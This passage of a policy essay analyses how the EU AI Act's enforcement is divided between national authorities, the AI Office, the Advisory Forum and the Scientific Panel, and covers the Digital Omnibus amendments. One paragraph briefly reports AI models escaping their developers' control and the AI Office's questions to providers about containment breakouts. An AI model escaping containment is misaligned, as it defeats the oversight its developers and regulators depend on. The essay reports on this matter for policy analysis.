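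Giving the AI Board the EDPB's power would not help here. Article 65 of the GDPR mainly covers cross-border cases, and the GDPR does not apply to police investigations. Those fall under a separate directive, which only lets the EDPB advise. The EDPB consists mainly of data protection authorities that must by law be independent of their governments, while governments choose the AI Board's members. A binding vote by the AI Board would therefore have governments judging one another's police, which they might prefer to avoid.

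### What governments kept in 2026

Governments have several reasons to want enforcement to stay national. They regard the organisation of their own administrations as a national matter, which Novelli et al. call "administrative sovereignty". They can also say that a banking or medical regulator understands its industry better than an AI specialist in Brussels does. On policing, they can point to the EU treaties, which require the Union to respect each state's responsibility for law and order.

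The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reflects these arguments. It extends the AI Office's supervision but leaves several fields to national authorities, especially where specialised regulators already exist. The table shows how the amended Article 75 divides supervision between them.

| AI system or use | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot whose provider, or a company in the same group, built the underlying model | AI Office |
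| AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool built on an unrelated company's model | National authority |
| AI in a regulated product such as a medical device, even if one company built both the AI and its model | National authority |
| Safety software for critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid | National authority |
| AI provided by police or border authorities, or by banks for their financial services | National authority |
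| AI that helps judges research or apply the law | National authority |
| An unrelated employer's or public body's use of any AI system | National authority |

The exceptions for products, infrastructure, policing, finance and justice apply to systems that would otherwise come under the AI Office because of who built the model. The original Article 75 did not contain these exceptions, so the Omnibus also returned some supervision to the states.

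The Omnibus dealt with most of the Irish problem, because the AI Office now supervises the largest technology companies' own chatbots and platform features. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. But the Omnibus did little about the Hungarian problem, because each state still supervises its own police.

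Governments' delay in creating national authorities weakens their case for keeping power. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU cite it as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Governments have a good argument for supervising banks and medical devices through regulators that already know the field. The argument is much weaker for live facial recognition, where independence from the government that runs the police matters more than expertise.

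### A narrower power than the authors propose

Novelli et al. want a mechanism within the AI Board for correcting national decisions, but the Act's rules on notified bodies offer a better model. Under Article 37, the Commission can investigate a notified body that may be unfit for its work. If it finds the body unfit and the member state fails to correct the problem, the Commission can itself suspend or withdraw the body's status through an implementing act, which a committee of member states can block.

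The EU could add a similar procedure for the Act's banned practices. The Commission would first ask the national authority to investigate by a deadline, and could take over the case if the authority refused. The EU courts could review the Commission's decision. Unlike Article 81 or a copy of the EDPB's power, this procedure could be used against a state that does nothing, and it would leave ordinary supervision of products and banks with the current authorities. Governments would probably resist letting the Commission investigate their police, and some would doubt that a political body should have this power. But governments have already accepted EU limits on police use of live facial recognition, and each now largely controls whether anyone enforces those limits against its own police.

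## Expert advice, coordination between regulators and rules that can adapt

Supervising AI takes technical experts, whom public authorities struggle to recruit, so the Act gives them two advisory bodies: the Advisory Forum of industry, civil society and academia, and the Scientific Panel of independent experts. Novelli and colleagues think one body could do both jobs.

### Should the Forum and the Panel merge?

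Novelli and colleagues argue that the two bodies have similar members and overlapping tasks. They also object that the AI Board hears the Panel's views only indirectly, through the AI Office, which attends Board meetings without a vote. A merged body could advise every institution directly, and its members would discuss technical and social questions together. They doubt that GPAI models require fundamentally different knowledge from other AI. They suggest subcommittees to keep the merged body from becoming overloaded or losing its specialist expertise. If a merger proved impossible, they would accept a clearer division of tasks and a joint annual report.

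The main problem with merging the Panel and the Forum is that the Panel can trigger enforcement. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission can respond by classifying or evaluating the model, and the case may end in a fine. Panel members must therefore be independent of AI providers, but the Forum includes companies by design, and Novelli and colleagues themselves call it an "institutionalised form of lobbying". In a merged body, a provider's employees could argue against an alert about their own model, or in favour of an alert about a rival's.

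A subcommittee that excluded companies would avoid this, but it would just be the Scientific Panel with a new name. The merger would then achieve little beyond joint meetings, which the two bodies can hold without merging.

The Panel's independence is a much better reason for keeping it separate from the Forum than the idea that overlapping bodies can cover for each other. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six AI governance arrangements, treats such redundancy as a requirement for institutions that have to withstand stress. But a body can only cover for another if it can do the same work. The Forum cannot issue alerts, and the Panel does not represent the people and companies that the rules affect.

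### What the two bodies have done so far

The Commission appointed both bodies on 1 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the Panel has 60 members, with at most three from any country. They serve renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and the others work for public-sector, research or civil society organisations. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

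The Panel has already helped with the Office's first difficult case. In October it held a special meeting with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen about AI models that had escaped their developers' control. It then supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. If those companies had held seats in a merged body, they might have seen the questions in advance.

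In late November the Panel was still planning its own work on subjects such as cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's account does not mention any alert.

The Forum is further behind. The Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. ECNL, a European group that works on civil society law, notes in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that only 36 represent registered non-profits. It also criticises the nine months the Commission took to select members after applications closed. In that time the Forum missed the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus and the preparation of guidelines on high-risk systems. At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum elected one co-chair for its commercial members and one for the others. The members also discussed whether to advise on AI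 companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

The chairs of the Board and the Panel spoke at that meeting. Two days later, leaders of the Panel and the Forum joined a meeting of the Board, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Board can now hear from the Panel directly, which addresses part of the authors' complaint without a merger.

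A joint annual report would add little to this. The Forum must already publish a report each year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*, and a warning about a dangerous model can't wait for one. A joint report might also play down disagreements between companies and scientists that the Commission ought to know about.

### Would a hub have helped with ChatGPT?

Many other EU bodies deal with AI, including those for cybersecurity, medicines, banking and intellectual property. Novelli and colleagues want them to coordinate better, either through a stronger network of agencies or through a new AI Coordination Hub that would take joint decisions.

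Their example is Italy's suspension of ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. No other EU authority did the same. The suspension ended about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added an age check and clearer privacy information. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

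This is a weak example because the authorities that disagreed all belonged to the same network and applied the same law. OpenAI had no EU headquarters at the time, so it had no lead authority under the GDPR and each national regulator could act alone. The EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT within weeks. Any authority could also have asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, and the EDPB can issue a binding decision if an authority doesn't follow its opinion. The data protection authorities therefore already had a stronger mechanism than the hub would give them.

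A hub would make more sense where regulators apply different laws. Suppose an AI authority wants a recruitment company to test its software for bias, which requires data on applicants' ethnicity, and a data protection authority objects to the company holding that data. The two could discuss a solution in the hub, but the article gives the hub no legal power to impose one. Adding such a power would be difficult, because the EU treaties put data protection under the control of independent authorities. Lawmakers have already dealt with much of this conflict. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to correct bias, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to other providers and to companies that use AI systems.

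The table compares the hub with arrangements that already exist.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Board | Member states' representatives | Advise, and let national authorities share information in sub-groups |
| EDPB | Data protection authorities | Bind its members in some disputes under the GDPR |
| High-Level Group under the Digital Markets Act | Networks of telecoms, data protection, competition, consumer and media regulators | Advise the Commission |
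| Cooperation under Article 77 of the AI Act | Market surveillance authorities and national bodies that protect fundamental rights | Exchange documents and assist each other |
| EU Agencies Network | EU agencies | Share experience and services |
| Proposed hub | All bodies involved in regulating AI | Take joint decisions, though with no stated legal force |

The hub would bring together more regulators than any of these, but some obstacles to cooperation are legal. For example, the AI Office and the Commission's platform regulators may both investigate a chatbot inside a social network. Under a recital of the Digital Omnibus, each needs the company's agreement to use information that the other has obtained. Lawmakers would have to change that restriction, because neither the hub nor the forum of digital regulators that Zenner and Koomen propose could remove it.

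### Learning from enforcement

Novelli and colleagues propose a learning unit that would compare the enforcement bodies' practices, with help from competence centres in the member states, alongside reviews of the Office and the Board.

Governments already do some of this. At the Board's November meeting, they compared their experience of market surveillance, regulatory sandboxes and banned practices, according to Uuk. A permanent unit could do this more thoroughly, for instance by comparing how long national authorities take to handle complaints. But a unit inside the AI Office would have to judge the Office's own mistakes.

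The Act also requires the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. In 2026 lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December. Lawmakers had to amend the Act because the Commission cannot add a banned practice by delegated act.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* credits Novelli and colleagues with mapping the Act's institutions, but it treats learning as a flow of information between companies and lawmakers. The Act puts pressure on companies to work out how to comply with its general requirements. National authorities, the AI Office and the Forum gather evidence from this process, such as incident reports and sandbox results, which the Commission can then use to revise the rules. On this view, a unit that only compared regulators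 would miss much of what companies learn.

According to the paper, the Forum passes stakeholders' views to the Commission, while the Panel mainly advises other enforcement bodies. This difference is another reason to doubt that they duplicate each other.

More controversially, the paper argues that some legal uncertainty is useful, because people discover what a vague requirement should mean by trying to apply it. Regulators may cut this process short if they fix the details too early. The argument is theoretical, and the paper accepts that uncertainty also makes companies hesitate to invest. Still, the argument conflicts with Novelli and colleagues' wish for uniform enforcement from the start, because countries that interpret a rule differently may learn more about which interpretation works, though the differences would burden companies that operate in several of them.

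### The computing threshold

A model's size and the amount of its training data determine whether it crosses the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. With twice as much data, the same model would take about 1.26 × 10^25 and exceed it.

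Novelli and colleagues cite research on models whose parameters can take only three values as evidence that the threshold is going out of date. That technique mainly reduces the resources needed to run a model, whereas the threshold is based on the number of operations used to train it. Their broader point is still right, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

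Lawmakers left the threshold unchanged in the Digital Omnibus and kept the Commission's power to change it by delegated act. The Commission does not appear to have used that power. It can also classify a model that falls below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Panel, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. This second power matters more than the exact threshold, because no number of operations can separate dangerous models from harmless ones for long.

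### Contesting a classification

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission classifies a model under its other criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. It can also go to court. Novelli and colleagues expected providers below the threshold to use these rights most. They worried that rich companies would use them to delay the stricter safety duties. No provider is publicly known to have contested a classification.

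The authors compare this with Amazon's and Zalando's challenges to their classification as very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Both companies sued in 2023, and the EU's General Court dismissed both cases in 2025. A court challenge doesn't normally suspend a Commission decision, so a provider would usually have to follow the stricter rules while it waited for a judgment. Although two years is a long time in AI, the risk of delay is therefore smaller than the authors suggest.

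### Approving changes in advance

AI systems often change after they go on sale, and a high-risk system that changes substantially needs a new assessment of whether it meets the Act's requirements. Novelli and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) should not count as a substantial change unless it clearly adds risk, for example by removing safety features. They also suggest letting providers make later changes without a new assessment if they wrote a plan for those changes and regulators examined it before the system went on sale.

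For example, a recruitment company might plan to retrain its software every three months and set a limit on how far the software's error rates for men and women may differ. Retraining within that limit would need no further approval. The plan would not cover adapting the software to choose which employees to dismiss.

The Act already allows a version of this. Under Article 43, when a system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider planned at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. But most providers of the high-risk systems the Act lists assess their own products, so no regulator would examine their plans beforehand in the way the authors want.

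In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews similar plans for medical devices. Rost rates the FDA's overall accountability for AI devices as strong, but notes that most of them are narrow systems and the FDA had authorised no generative ones. The American experience therefore supports change plans for a scan-reading tool more than for a system built on a GPAI model.

### Systems already on the market

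Novelli and colleagues' last objection is to the exemption for products launched before the rules apply. Under the original Act, high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 were exempt until their design changed significantly. They thought that this favoured established companies over newcomers and fitted poorly with the principles of product safety law. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union tied the exemption to the new start dates for the high-risk rules. Companies therefore have 16 more months to launch exempt systems for the uses that the Act lists, and 24 more for AI in regulated products.

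| Product | Launched before | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | No compliance with the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The date above for that type of system | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
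| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate images, audio, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marking of their output by 2 December 2026 |

The bans on certain practices apply whatever the launch date.

For GPAI models, the advantage is temporary and probably small, because developers replace their models often. For high-risk systems, it could last for many years. Under EU product law, the date that matters is usually when a company places each individual item on the market. Under a recital of the Omnibus, it is instead when the company sold the first unit of a type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment tool on 1 December 2027 could therefore still sell the same design to private employers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, all of which would apply to a competitor that launched a day later.

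The exemption spares companies from reassessing products their customers already use. But it also gives them a reason not to change an old design, even when a significant change would make it safer.
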